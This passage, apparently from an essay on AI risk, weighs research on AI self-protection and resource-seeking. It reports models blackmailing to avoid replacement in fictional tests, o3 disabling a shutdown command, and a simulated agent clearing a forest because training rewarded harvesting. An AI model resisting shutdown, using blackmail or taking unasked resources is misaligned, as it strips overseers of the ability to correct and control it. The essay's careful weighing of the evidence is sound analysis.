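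Tests of self-protection are harder to interpret. In 2025 Anthropic placed models from several companies in fictional office scenarios and gave them information that they were about to be replaced, and many resorted to blackmail. The same year, Palisade Research, a group that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 often disabled a shutdown command to finish its task. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that this kind of resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutdown came first. The resistance may have come from unclear priorities rather than an attempt to survive.

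These cases weaken the claim that AI systems never seek resources unasked. They are poor evidence that an AI would take everything it could, because each system took a small amount in a narrow setting. They are even weaker evidence that an AI would take living matter, because the resources were access, computing time and money. Taking more computing time uses more of whatever fuel supplies the local grid, but that fuel is seldom wood.

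The closest example of a machine stripping a forest comes from a simulation that Thorstad describes. Researchers trained a simple agent to harvest trees in a world where trees were plentiful, and it learned to cut them down as fast as possible. In worlds with fewer trees, it cut until the forest was gone. It did this because training had rewarded it for harvesting trees and it had not learned to leave any standing, not because it could use the wood as fuel.
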